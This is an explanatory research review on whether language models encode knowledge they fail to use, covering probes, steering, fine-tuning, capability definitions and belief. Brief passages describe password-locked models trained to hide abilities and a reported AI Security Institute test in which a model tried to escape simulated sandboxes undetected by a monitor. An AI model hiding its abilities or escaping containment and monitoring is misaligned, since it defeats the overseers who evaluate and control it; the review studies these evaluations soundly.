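Both studies show that models can recognise some correct answers they are unlikely to write, and that this recognition is visible in their output scores. P(True) was always the best external score, and in Llama it accounted for much of what the writing probabilities had missed.

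The remaining gap was smaller in the logic task. The probe's relative advantage over the margin there was about 9 per cent for the smallest model and under 1 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter one, compared with 14 to 57 per cent for factual questions. The comparison is rough, because *K* is based on rankings of answers within each question, while AUC is based on a single ranking of all the cases. The tasks also differ in that the logic prompts contain everything the model needs, whereas the factual questions depend on facts learned in training.

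The exact size of the factual gap is also in doubt, because the definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score and the study tested only three. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) shows how much more the output scores can contain. The researchers asked models that accept images whether a picture contained, for example, a blue sphere. The scores for "Yes" and "No" mostly reflected things that affected the answer, such as how blurred the picture was. But classifiers trained on many more of the highest output scores could also identify the sphere's size and material, which the question hadn't mentioned. A classifier trained on many output scores might therefore rank factual answers better than P(True), which uses only two.

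The probe also had the advantage of training on 2,000 labelled questions of the same four kinds, while the external scores had no training. In its training data, the correct answers were the model's default answers, and the wrong ones came from much more random sampling. The probe may have learned a difference in style between them. It might then favour reference answers because a database supplied them in a tidy form, even when the model never produced the answer itself. A baseline that used only the text of each answer would test this. The factual gap is still better evidence than the unanimous YES answers that the output layer misses a fact, though the size of the gap is uncertain.

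The practical gain was small. Choosing among the 1,000 sampled answers with the probe raised average accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent, while choosing the answer the model was most likely to write gave 22.3 per cent. Accuracy rose to 32.0 per cent when the researchers added the reference answer to the candidates, but outside an experiment that would require already having the right answer.

### Looking up a value

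*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) tests models with the right answer in the prompt, so they don't need to remember any facts. The prompt might set KEY1 to "apple" and, after a long stretch of filler, KEY2 to "banana". After more filler, the model must give the value of KEY1. Each value is one of about 50 possible words. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B was right 20.0 per cent of the time. In 64.1 per cent of its errors, it gave another of these words.

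On those errors, a probe on the last layer identified the right word 73.9 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for guessing. The model's own highest-scoring word was always wrong on them, but only because the researchers selected them for that reason, so it is fairer to compare the two across all trials. The selected errors make up about 51 per cent of trials (0.800 × 0.641), so the probe would be right on at least about 38 per cent of all trials even if it failed on all the rest. The model's highest-scoring word among the 50 was right on 25.5 per cent. The probe therefore does better across all trials, which fits the second diagnosis.

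A fixed correction for each word wouldn't repair these errors, because the wrong word that scores highly changes from prompt to prompt. The model often gives a higher score to a value that appeared more recently, so lowering the scores of recent values might help.

With 512 tokens of filler, the model never answered correctly, and the probe's success on the selected errors fell to 39.0 per cent. In a harder version, which gives one key several values and asks for the first, the probe's success fell from 35.4 to 12.4 per cent over the same distances. As the distance grows, the right value also becomes harder to read from the activations, so the failure increasingly fits the third diagnosis.

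### Counting repetitions in a video

Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026), in *RepProbe*, asked language models that accept video to count repeated movements, such as exercises. They trained a probe to predict the count from the last layer's activations at the end of the prompt. The output layer uses these same activations to produce the first token of the answer. On real clips with 14 to 20 repetitions, Qwen3-VL-8B's answer was within one of the correct count 4.7 per cent of the time, compared with 39.4 per cent for the probe.

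The models often repeated the same few numbers. When the researchers compared only the scores for the words "one" to "twenty", Qwen3-VL settled on "fifteen" and another model, Cosmos-Reason2-8B, on "eighteen". The first diagnosis could also apply here, with twenty possible answers. If "fifteen" gets a large bonus whatever the video shows, it can score highest every time even if the other scores follow the true count. Subtracting each word's average score across videos would remove this bonus. If the corrected answers were still poor, the second diagnosis would be more likely.

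The probe did even better on simulated clips, where, for example, a disc flashes a set number of times. On clips with 14 to 20 repetitions, the probe's count was within one of the correct number 93.5 per cent of the time, while Qwen3-VL's answers never came that close. But the researchers' standard setting gives the model 16 frames per clip, so at the highest counts there are too few frames to show each repetition separately. The probe may be detecting a pattern that each count leaves in the sampled frames, and there would be no reason to expect the model to treat that pattern as a count.

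### Answer scores that collapse onto one label

In *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, Yan, Wang and Pan (2026) applied a correction of this kind to logic problems whose possible answers were true, false and unknown. They scored each answer by adding the log-probabilities of all its tokens, including a closing tag. On 1,000 problems with unfamiliar vocabulary, Qwen3.5-9B gave "unknown" the highest score 999 times.

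They then added a fixed number to each answer's score. One of the three numbers can stay at 0, so they had to choose only two. They chose these on other problems, without using the correct answers, so that the model would predict each answer about equally often. In one problem where the right answer was "true", the original scores were −5.89 for "true", −6.18 for "false" and −3.49 for "unknown". Adding 3.25 to "true" and 1.55 to "false" made the scores −2.64, −4.63 and −3.49, so "true" now had the highest score.

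The table gives the accuracy of each method on the problems with unfamiliar vocabulary.

| Model | Whole answer | Whole answer, corrected | First token only | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 33.3% | 38.1% | 33.3% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 33.3% | 57.0% | 55.2% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.3% | 60.2% | 56.8% | 83.0% |

Balancing the predictions can't explain the improvement by itself, because choosing each answer equally often at random would still be right only a third of the time. In the two larger models, the correction closes a little over half of the accuracy gap between the model's answers and the probe, which suggests a mixture of the first two diagnoses. In the smallest model, it closes only about 15 per cent of the gap, so the second diagnosis fits better.

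Much of the two larger models' apparent inability to solve these problems had a simpler cause, the way the test added up the scores. In the first-token column, where only the first token of the answer was scored, they were right more than half the time, but their accuracy fell to chance when the rest of the answer was included.

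## Trying to make the model act on what it encodes

Adding two chosen numbers to the answer scores nearly doubled Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on the logic problems. Two numbers can't contain the rules of logic, so the information behind the new answers must already have been in the model's scores. Any other repair that makes a model act correctly without adding knowledge of the task likewise shows that the model already had that knowledge.

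When researchers change a model to make it act on what it encodes, they have difficulty making sure that the change adds no knowledge. If they adjust millions of weights on thousands of solved examples, they may have taught the model the task. A failed attempt is also hard to interpret, because the model may have the knowledge but need a different change to use it.

### A chess network that imitates weak players

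Maia-2 is a chess network, not a language model, and it imitates human players. Its input includes the board and both players' ratings, which are grouped into 11 categories from below 1100 to 2000 and above. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested whether the network encodes less about a position when it imitates a weak player. The network's weights are the same at every rating, so any difference must come from the rating input.

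The researchers wrote programs to label 172 concepts about the current board. Of these, 128 concern whether a piece on a particular square is threatened, meaning it has more attackers than defenders. The others include forks, pins and control of open files. Linear probes for these concepts averaged 96.0 per cent accuracy after the first of the network's two transformer layers and 95.9 per cent after the second, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Each concept's accuracy varied little across ratings, with an average standard deviation of only 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at the highest rating were still about 93 per cent accurate at the lowest.

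The network's design makes some of this stability likely, because an earlier part of the network processes the board without the rating. The rating only affects how the transformer layers combine the results. The probes also don't test whether the network works out what will happen if a player ignores a threat, since their labels describe the current board.

The researchers selected 1.15 million positions in which the network blunders at the lowest rating, switches to the best move at some higher rating, and plays it at every rating above that. They defined a blunder as a move that reduces the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points.

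### Two ways to improve the moves

The first repair changed only the output layer, which turns the final 1,024 activations into a score for each move and holds 8.2 per cent of the network's weights. The researchers retrained a separate copy of this layer for each of the 71 concepts that had at least 500 suitable positions. A position was suitable if the concept was present, the best move dealt with it, and the network's move at the lowest rating did not. Dealing with a threatened piece means moving or defending it. The researchers trained each copy to choose the best move, whatever the rating.

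The other repair was steering. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations and found the features most closely associated with each concept. They then multiplied up to 20 of these features by a factor between 2 and 20, using training positions to choose the number of features and the factor. As a control, they did the same with random features.

The table shows how often the network chose the best move in positions left out of training.

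| Rating given to the network | No change | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

At ratings where the network had originally chosen a wrong move, retraining reduced the share of blunders from 52.5 to 8.0 per cent, and steering reduced it to 32.1 per cent.

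### Whether the new output layers recover knowledge or learn it

The experiment uses only positions where the network always finds the best move when the rating is set to 2000 or above, and never finds it below 1100, so the 14.4 per cent in the lowest band must come entirely from the 1100–1199 category. The network's weights already contain what it needs to find these moves, without any further training. The open question is whether the activations at a low rating also contain enough information to find the best move. The experiment does not cover positions that the network gets wrong at every rating.

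The new output layers may have learned a special correction for low ratings. To test this, Jiao and colleagues retrained them using only activations from the highest rating, where the network already chose the right move. The retrained layers can't have learned such a correction, but they still reached 80.0 per cent in the lowest band, almost as much as before.

When the researchers applied each new layer to positions for other concepts, it did worse on average than the original layer in every band above the lowest. They conclude that each layer recovers knowledge of its own concept rather than improving at chess in general.

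Neither control rules out a simpler explanation. Suppose the concept is that Black has a poorly defended piece on e5. In every training and test position for this concept, the best move responds to this, normally by capturing on e5. An output layer could do well by adding a constant to the score of every move that ends on e5, without reading the threat from the activations. It could learn this constant from high-rating examples alone, and the constant would spoil its play in other positions, so both controls would give the results the researchers found. All but 28 of the 172 concepts are about one particular square, so at least 43 of the 71 retrained layers could have used a shortcut like this.

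Retraining only the constants in the output layer, not its weights, would show how much of the gain comes from such shortcuts. Even without the shortcuts, the researcher supplies useful information by choosing the layer for the concept that matters in each position. A single repaired network would therefore not achieve the 82.8 per cent in ordinary games.

Steering had a smaller effect but leaves less room for learning, because the researchers chose only two numbers for each concept and rating. Multiplying a feature that is at zero leaves it at zero, so the edit can strengthen the signal for a threat that the network has detected but can't create one. Steering random features had almost no effect, and the accuracy of the board probes changed by less than one percentage point. This is good evidence that low-rating activations contain useful information that the network normally gives too little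 weight, although here too the researchers specified which concept to emphasise.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* trained language models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The password brings out these abilities, much as a high rating makes Maia-2 play better. Jiao and colleagues say their results don't show whether language models asked to act like a novice work in the same way.

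### Missed hazards in medical triage

*Interpretability without actionability*, the medical study mentioned earlier, is the clearest case of an attempted fix that mostly failed. Its researchers gave models 400 patient cases, 144 of which physicians had judged to contain a hazard, such as an overdose or a dangerous drug combination. The models had to assess each case and recommend what to do. A program counted a hazard as detected if the reply contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

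The probe with the AUC of 0.982 read the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B. Qwen's own answers detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1 per cent) and wrongly flagged 40 of the 256 harmless cases. Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, detected 51 hazards.

The researchers tried four repairs:

- In Steerling-8B, they set the 20 concepts most closely associated with the type of hazard to fixed values.
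- In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 14 and raised the 20 features most closely associated with hazards to their average level in correctly detected cases.
- They calculated the difference between Qwen's average activations for detected and missed hazards at layer 22, and added it to the activations of the last token.
- They did the same at layer 23, where the probe worked best.

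| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, hazard features raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
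| Qwen, layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The Steerling-8B results cover only the cases written by physicians. Setting hazard concepts to zero worked best of the fixed settings, which is odd because it should make hazards harder to detect. Editing random concepts worked about as well, so the edit probably just disturbed the model.

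The autoencoder edit changed none of Qwen's outputs, even at double strength or with random features. The researchers think later layers compensated for it, but the edit may never have reached the model's computation. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a check that could help rule this out. Before testing any repair, its author confirmed that an edit of zero strength left the output unchanged and that stronger edits had larger effects.

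The strongest edit at layer 23 did best, correcting 15 more hazards than it lost. Even this result is uncertain, because the researchers calculated the direction from the same cases they then tried to correct, and ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at that strength. The reported corrections and losses also cover only the hazards. An edit that made Qwen recommend a doctor for every patient would correct all 79 misses and lose nothing, but it would raise a false alarm in every harmless case.

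### The 53-point gap

The study's gap of 53 percentage points is the probe's AUC minus the model's hit rate. These are different measures, and the two are better compared by hit rate. The probe's accuracy was 96.25 per cent, so it was wrong on 15 of the 400 cases. Even if all 15 were missed hazards, it detected 129 of the 144 hazards, or 89.6 per cent, which is at least 44 points above the model's hit rate.

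Much of this gap comes from how the program scored the replies. It counted "call your doctor" as a detection but not "contact the patient's healthcare provider", although the prompt presented the message as shared by a care coordinator. When the researchers improved the program, Qwen's hit rate rose to 72.9 per cent, leaving a gap in hit rates of between 17 and 27 points. Scoring may also explain some of the remaining gap, because 21 of the hazards concern privacy and a reply that identified a privacy problem without recommending medical care could still count as a miss.

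A different problem with the probe's score is that a case's source partly predicts whether it is a hazard. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazards but only 68 of the 256 harmless cases. The others were real messages about patients in Medicaid, a US public health insurance programme. Using only the source, a classifier that called every physician-written case a hazard and every real message harmless would detect 132 of 144 hazards (91.7 per cent) and correctly clear 188 of 256 harmless cases (73.4 per cent). The AUC of a yes-or-no classifier is the average of these two rates, so it would score about 0.83 without assessing any patient's condition. The study doesn't report this figure, which is calculated from its case counts.

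However, the difference in source between physician-written cases and real messages can't explain the whole result. There are 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs of a hazard and a harmless case, and an AUC of 0.982 means the probe misranks about 660 of them. Physicians wrote both cases in 8,976 pairs, and even if all the errors were among these, the probe's AUC on physician-written cases would still be about 0.93. Only 2,256 pairs consist of two real messages, and if all the errors were among those, the AUC on real messages would be about 0.71. The overall score is therefore weak evidence of how well the probe works on real messages, which contain only 12 hazards.

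Physician-written hazards may also differ in vocabulary from physician-written harmless cases. The probe's input was an average over all the tokens in the prompt, and its AUC was already 0.964 at the first layer measured, where the model has done very little computation. Later layers raised it by only 0.018. The probe may mostly detect words that are common in descriptions of emergencies. A model can encode such words without encoding that the patient needs urgent care, and in that case it may have little hidden knowledge that a repair could bring into its answers.

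The researchers suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that flags cases for human review. This wouldn't require the language model to act on what it encodes, but the probe would first have to prove reliable on many more real messages.

### Why a failed repair proves little

Steering can fail even when a model is known to have the ability. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, trained models to show certain abilities only when given a password, then tried to elicit those abilities without it. Fine-tuning worked best and examples in the prompt worked fairly well, but steering was ineffective. The triage researchers would have seen the same failure if they had used only steering on these models.

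One reason is that a direction that is good for reading a fact may be poor for changing behaviour. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tested seven ways of choosing a direction to make answers more accurate, including a probe's weights and the average difference between right and wrong answers. In small tests, all seven changed the model's output, but not in the intended way. A probe can use anything that correlates with its label, and changing a correlate needn't change the answer. Similarly, in the key-and-door maze, pushing activations towards a chosen move worked no better than pushing them in a random direction.

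Steering can make the behaviour worse. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, pushing the activations along the direction that identifies invented names increased the number of made-up answers. The researchers attribute this to a process near the output that copies the name from the question and outweighs the signal that the name is unfamiliar. They found the same mismatch between detection and control in four models, and it was present before the models were trained to follow instructions.

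A steering edit also makes the same change in every case. If a model fails to act on a hazard for different reasons in different patients, no single direction will correct all the errors. Fine-tuning can make more complicated changes, so it succeeds more often, but its successes are harder to interpret.

### Four hundred geometry examples

*Decodable but Not Actionable* (Liang, Cheng and Wajid, 2026) compared fine-tuning with several controls. The language models read a text description of a technical drawing, with the coordinates and sizes of its lines and circles. They then had to choose one of eight labels for the relation between two elements, such as parallel, perpendicular, tangent or no relation.

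The researchers scored answers by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the eight labels, and give chance as 0.125. Probes on eight models scored 0.68 to 0.73, but the models' own answers scored 0.03 to 0.34. Mistral-7B chose "coincident" for 99.8 per cent of pairs. Correcting for such biases raised the models' scores only to between 0.14 and 0.38, so a wrong threshold explains a small part of the problem. Steering from "no relation" towards "parallel" worked in at most 7 per cent of cases, no better than steering in random directions.

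The researchers then fine-tuned three models on 400 labelled pairs, 50 for each label. They used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small sets of additional weights. For comparison, they trained two simpler classifiers on the same pairs. One was a linear probe on the original model's activations, and the other was a set of decision trees that received only the measurements of the two elements.

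| Model | Before training | After fine-tuning | Probe | Measurements only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.089 | 0.637 | 0.611 | 0.484 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.141 | 0.680 | 0.627 | 0.475 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.129 | 0.699 | 0.624 | 0.475 |

The comparison with decision trees shows that the models' activations make the task easier to learn from a few examples, but not that the models had already worked out the relations. An encoding that makes the slopes of two lines easy to compare would also help a model learn what "parallel" means from 50 examples. With far more training data, the decision trees reached about 0.70 from the measurements alone, so everything needed to learn the relations is in the input.

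Fine-tuning can change both the activations and how the model turns them into answers. Liang and colleagues therefore say that its success doesn't show whether it brought out existing knowledge or taught the model something new. The fine-tuned models also did slightly better than the probes trained on the same examples. Fine-tuning may have improved the encoding, or it may only have helped the model make better use of information that a linear probe can't read.

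### How few examples are enough

The type of training doesn't show whether a model has recovered knowledge it already had or learned something new. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that training on good demonstrations can teach new behaviour, while reinforcement learning can simply make existing behaviour more frequent.

 Researchers need other evidence, and the number of examples required is a natural place to start.

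A model that already has an ability may only need to learn which ability the task calls for. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "What is 2 + 2?", which someone could answer with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example can show the model which kind of answer is wanted, but it can't teach a model to add.

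They measure how much a model absorbs from training as

EDL = Σ (ℓ*ᵢ* − *L*)

Here ℓ*ᵢ* is the model's loss on example *i* just before it trains on that example, and *L* is the trained model's average loss on new examples. The loss is −log₂ of the probability the model gives to the right label, so a model guessing evenly between two labels has a loss of 1 bit.

Suppose two models start at chance and both reach a loss of 0.1 bits after 100 examples. One has a loss of 1 bit on the first two examples and 0.1 on the rest, so its EDL is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 bits. The other improves steadily, with an average loss of 0.55, so its EDL is 100 × 0.45 = 45 bits. Both models have the same scores before and after training, but the second had to absorb 25 times as much information.

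Donoway and colleagues report that the information a model absorbs per example falls steadily when training brings out an existing ability, but can rise at first when training teaches a new one. Teaching models a skill such as multiplication in advance reduced the information needed for the later task by a factor of about 10 to 100. However, the measure depends on the training method, and a model that is only learning the answer format can also improve quickly at first.

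Researchers can also limit how many weights they train. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. A hundred 32-bit weights can store at most 3,200 bits, which is too little for a large body of facts but could be enough for a simple rule.

How quickly a model learns a fact doesn't clearly show whether it already encoded that fact. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a model learned medical codes faster when it already had some latent knowledge of them, but the difference was one of degree. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) found that abilities which fine-tuning appeared to have removed could return after a few training steps. In that case,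 the researchers knew the model had once had the ability. Without such knowledge, nobody can say how many steps are too many to count as recovery rather than new learning, as *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) points out.

### Testing facts that the training left out

Deeb and Roger's solution is to train on some facts and test on others that nobody could infer from them. They studied models after *unlearning*, which is training meant to remove knowledge. One of their datasets lists twentieth-century events and their years. Learning the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so if training on some events restores the right years for the rest, the model must still have stored them. With about 630 facts for training and 157 for testing, this method recovered at least 88 per cent of the accuracy the models had before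 unlearning.

The same test is harder to apply to a skill, because a model can learn a general rule from examples and apply it to new cases. The geometry models answered correctly on new drawings, but they had trained on all eight relations. A stricter test would leave two relations out of the training examples and check whether the model began to name those correctly too.

Retraining a layer of Maia-2 for one chess concept didn't improve its play on the others. If a low rating simply switched off the network's use of chess knowledge, training on one concept might switch it back on for all of them. The result suggests that the network reduces its use of each concept separately, or that each new layer learned something specific to the positions it was trained on.

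### Repeating the repair on a model without the knowledge

The most direct control is to give the same training to a model that can't have the knowledge. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this with Phi-1.5, which was released before their dataset of fictional authors existed. They trained it on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions from the dataset, then tested it on the remaining questions. Its accuracy rose significantly even though it had no knowledge of these authors to recover, so the questions must have contained patterns that helped it guess.

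Even a prompt can add knowledge. Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the answers to a biology test until it had memorised them, then searched for a string of tokens that helped the trained model answer. Placing this string before each question raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. By their estimate, a string of 100 tokens can carry about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to encode the answers to half the test. A short instruction written without access to the answers is much less likely to add knowledge.

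The control model should lack only the knowledge in question. An untrained network is a poor control for a language task because it also cannot read the prompt. For checkmate, a researcher could train a second chess model on the same games with the final moves and results removed. It would learn how the pieces move but would rarely, if ever, see a checkmate. The researcher could then fine-tune both models on the same 20 checkmates by queens and test them on checkmates by knights. If both improved equally, the fine-tuning would have taught them to recognise checkmate. Only a larger gain in the original model would be evidence that it had encoded checkmate before fine-tuning.

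## Wording the result of a capability evaluation

Suppose a model plays 41 per cent of the available checkmates in a test, and a better prompt raises this to 83 per cent. An evaluator could report either figure as the model's ability to give mate, or train a probe and report that the model nearly always "knows" when mate is available. Evaluators have no agreed rule for choosing among these. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) lists the lack of a rigorous conception of capabilities among the field's open problems.

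### Succeeding when it tries

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model has the capability to do a task if it would reliably succeed when it tried. They reach this definition by showing the flaws in simpler ones.

A single success or failure is too little evidence of whether a model can do a task. A program that outputs random tokens will eventually produce any answer, and a model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another. Many evaluators therefore assume that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions. But reliable success can be a coincidence. Someone who seems able to tell Ming vases from forgeries may have memorised these particular vases, or may be sorting worn vases from well-kept ones. A model made to answer "57" to every question will answer "What is 23 + 34?" correctly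 without adding the numbers.

The full definition therefore requires some set of background conditions, such as a prompt and a sampling method, under which, across many questions, the model's output is correct if it is best explained as directed at the task. "Trying" means only that the output is best explained this way, and doesn't require the model to have intentions.

Harding and Sharadin also give a behavioural test for whether a model is trying to do a task. Its output should change when the question changes in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter. A model that is adding should change its answer if 23 becomes 24, but not if "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model can pass this test even if its answers are wrong, so it can try and fail.

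The word "reliably" still needs a numerical threshold. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets a minimum probability of success for each problem, to separate a stable capability from lucky guesses. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time would fall below any sensible minimum. Yet in 100 tries it would have a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of giving at least one correct answer, and if the problem were to find checkmate, a program could pick that answer out. Harding and Sharadin accept that the standard depends on the capability. For a harmful capability, a single success may be concerning.

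### What trying means for a chess model

After 1.f3 e5 2.g4, a model playing for mate should play Qh4. It should also play Qh4 after 1.g4 e5 2.f3, which leads to the same position. After 1.Nf3 e5 2.g4, it should play something else, because the knight could take a queen on h4. A model that only repeats the famous game will probably fail one of these checks.

Maia-2 is harder to classify. When it is given a low rating as input, the best explanation of its blunders is that it is predicting a weak player's moves, so missing a mate is weak evidence that it can't find one. Leela learned to choose winning moves, so this explanation doesn't apply to it.

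The result also depends on how the evaluator describes the task. Suppose Leela plays a quiet queen move and would play it whether or not mate was available. If the task is "give checkmate", the behavioural test counts this as not trying. If the task is "win the game", the test counts the same move as a failed attempt, because many other changes to the position would change it.

Harding and Sharadin's evaluation procedure discards every output on which the model didn't try. Suppose a model is given 1,000 chess positions with a checkmate available. It doesn't try to find the mate in 900 of them, tries in the other 100 and succeeds in 95 of those. The procedure would give it a success rate of 95 per cent. Harding and Sharadin warn against general claims about a model that tries on only a narrow range of questions. An evaluator can avoid the problem by reporting both how often the model tried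 and how often it succeeded when it tried.

A recent test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how far apart these figures can be. The institute had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes (isolated environments that restrict what a model can do) while a monitor watched them. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox undetected in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out. That figure excludes the runs in which it refused, which made up 64 per cent of its runs overall. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all runs there (0.36 × 0.45). The 45 per cent is the better estimate of the model's capability, while the 16 per cent estimates how often it actually escaped undetected. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards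 switched off, so neither figure describes the released product.

Different interventions can affect different parts of the definition. Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples in a prompt mainly get a model to try the intended task, while writing out its reasoning raises its chance of success once it tries. They think that training a model on human ratings to refuse harmful requests mostly makes it try to fulfill them less often, because a clever prompt or a little further training can undo the effect.

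This creates a difficulty for their definition. If such training worked perfectly and no prompt could make the model try, most people would say that it had lost the ability. The definition might still credit the model with the ability, since the model would succeed *if* it tried. Harding and Sharadin reply that the definition can also require the model to have a practically available action that would lead to success. An action is available to a language model to the extent that the model gives a reasonable probability to the text that carries it out.

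### From an encoded fact to a belief

"The model can give mate" describes an ability, whereas "The model knows that Qh4 is mate" describes a relation between the model and a proposition. Philosophers call such relations *propositional attitudes*, and belief and desire are the standard examples.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should try to read a system's attitudes, such as judgements and goals, from its mechanisms, because the same proposition can play very different roles. For example, a system that represents a coming war may be predicting it or aiming at it. Chalmers imagines a log of a chess program's attitudes that lists the goal of winning, a judgement with 0.8 confidence that a certain queen move wins, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A probe could detect the judgement, but it is not clear how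 one could detect the goals.

Theories of what a mental state represents usually rely on information (what the state reliably correlates with), use (what it makes the system respond to), or both. Probes provide evidence about information, and edits provide evidence about use. Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither is enough alone, since information works well for perception but poorly for abstract ideas, and use often leaves several interpretations open.

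One objection to saying that AI systems have beliefs is that only minds have beliefs and AI systems have no minds. Chalmers answers with a broader category of states that doesn't require a mind. For example, a thermostat represents that the room is at 60 degrees and aims at 70, and these states explain what it does. An evaluator can use this broader category without taking a position on machine minds, but then shouldn't suggest that the test has found a human-like belief.

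In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent the world, partly from the OthelloGPT experiments. They consider it an open question whether the models also have stable dispositions to act, which nearly every theory of belief requires. Their main worry is that a small change in a prompt's wording can change what a model does. If a model plays a checkmating move when prompted with "White to move" but misses it when prompted with "Your turn", it is hard to say that the model believes checkmate is available.

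Goldstein and Levinstein offer two possible replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent, with beliefs and goals that last only as long as the conversation. Or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things in different conversations without changing what it believes. Neither reply has much direct evidence yet, and they ask for more tests of how stable models' strategies are across prompts.

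### Whether internal evidence can settle the matter

Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to become easier as researchers learn more about models' internals, at least for theories that define belief by internal representations. Friedman and Duede (2026) doubt this in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They start from four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for belief in language models. A representation should usually be true (accuracy), fit with the model's other representations (coherence), work across many subjects (uniformity) and guide what the model does (use).

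Friedman and Duede argue that a state could meet these conditions without being a belief. It might instead be an *acceptance*, which means treating something as true for a practical purpose. A lawyer preparing a defence can accept that a client is innocent without believing it. Similarly, a model told that White has a mate in one could take this as given and play the most promising check, even if nothing else it computed indicated mate. A belief should hold steady across situations and respond to evidence, while an acceptance changes with what is at stake. To tell them apart, researchers have to vary the situation and watch what the model does, which a probe trained on true and false statements doesn't do.

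They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own. For language models, they suggest varying the training and instructions, the prompt, the available tools and how much of the earlier conversation the model receives.

But behaviour alone doesn't settle the matter either. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, described earlier for the maze agent, shows that the same actions fit many combinations of preferences and planning errors. Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test, but concede that it can't distinguish two abilities that always produce the same outputs, and that researchers may have to look inside the model. Friedman and Duede also accept that studying internal mechanisms can contribute.

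The two objections are compatible. Evaluators need both internal evidence and evidence from behaviour across varied situations to claim that a model believes something, but only a well-controlled probe to claim that the model encodes it. An evaluator who has tested one probe with one prompt should write that the model "encodes" the fact.

### A form with five lines

Here is how a result could look for a position the model hasn't seen. White has a king on g1, a rook on e1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a rook on a2 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. Moving the white rook to e8 is checkmate because Black's own pawns block the king's escape. If Black's h-pawn is on h6 instead, the same move is only check because the king can escape to h7.

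Calculating an AUC requires more than one position, so the evaluator collects 1,000 mate-in-one positions from newly generated games. The evaluator pairs each with a nearly identical position in which the same move gives check but not mate. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Line | Test | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | A probe trained on other games separates mates from their twins | Labels shuffled among positions with the same move number | AUC 0.96; control 0.52 |
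| Used | Edit the activations until the probe reads "not mate", and measure the mating move's average probability | An equally large edit to an irrelevant piece | Falls from 41% to 32%; control falls to 40% |
| Acted on | Give the game record and ask for a move | The same request for the twins | Plays the mate in 41% of positions; plays the same move in 30% of twins |
| Reported | Supply the move and ask whether it is mate | The same question for the twins | Answers yes for 88% of mates and 35% of twins |
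| Acted on after elicitation | Ask the model to check for mate before it moves, using the best of 20 prompts tried on other positions | The same prompt for the twins | Plays the mate in 83% of positions; plays the same move in 12% of twins |

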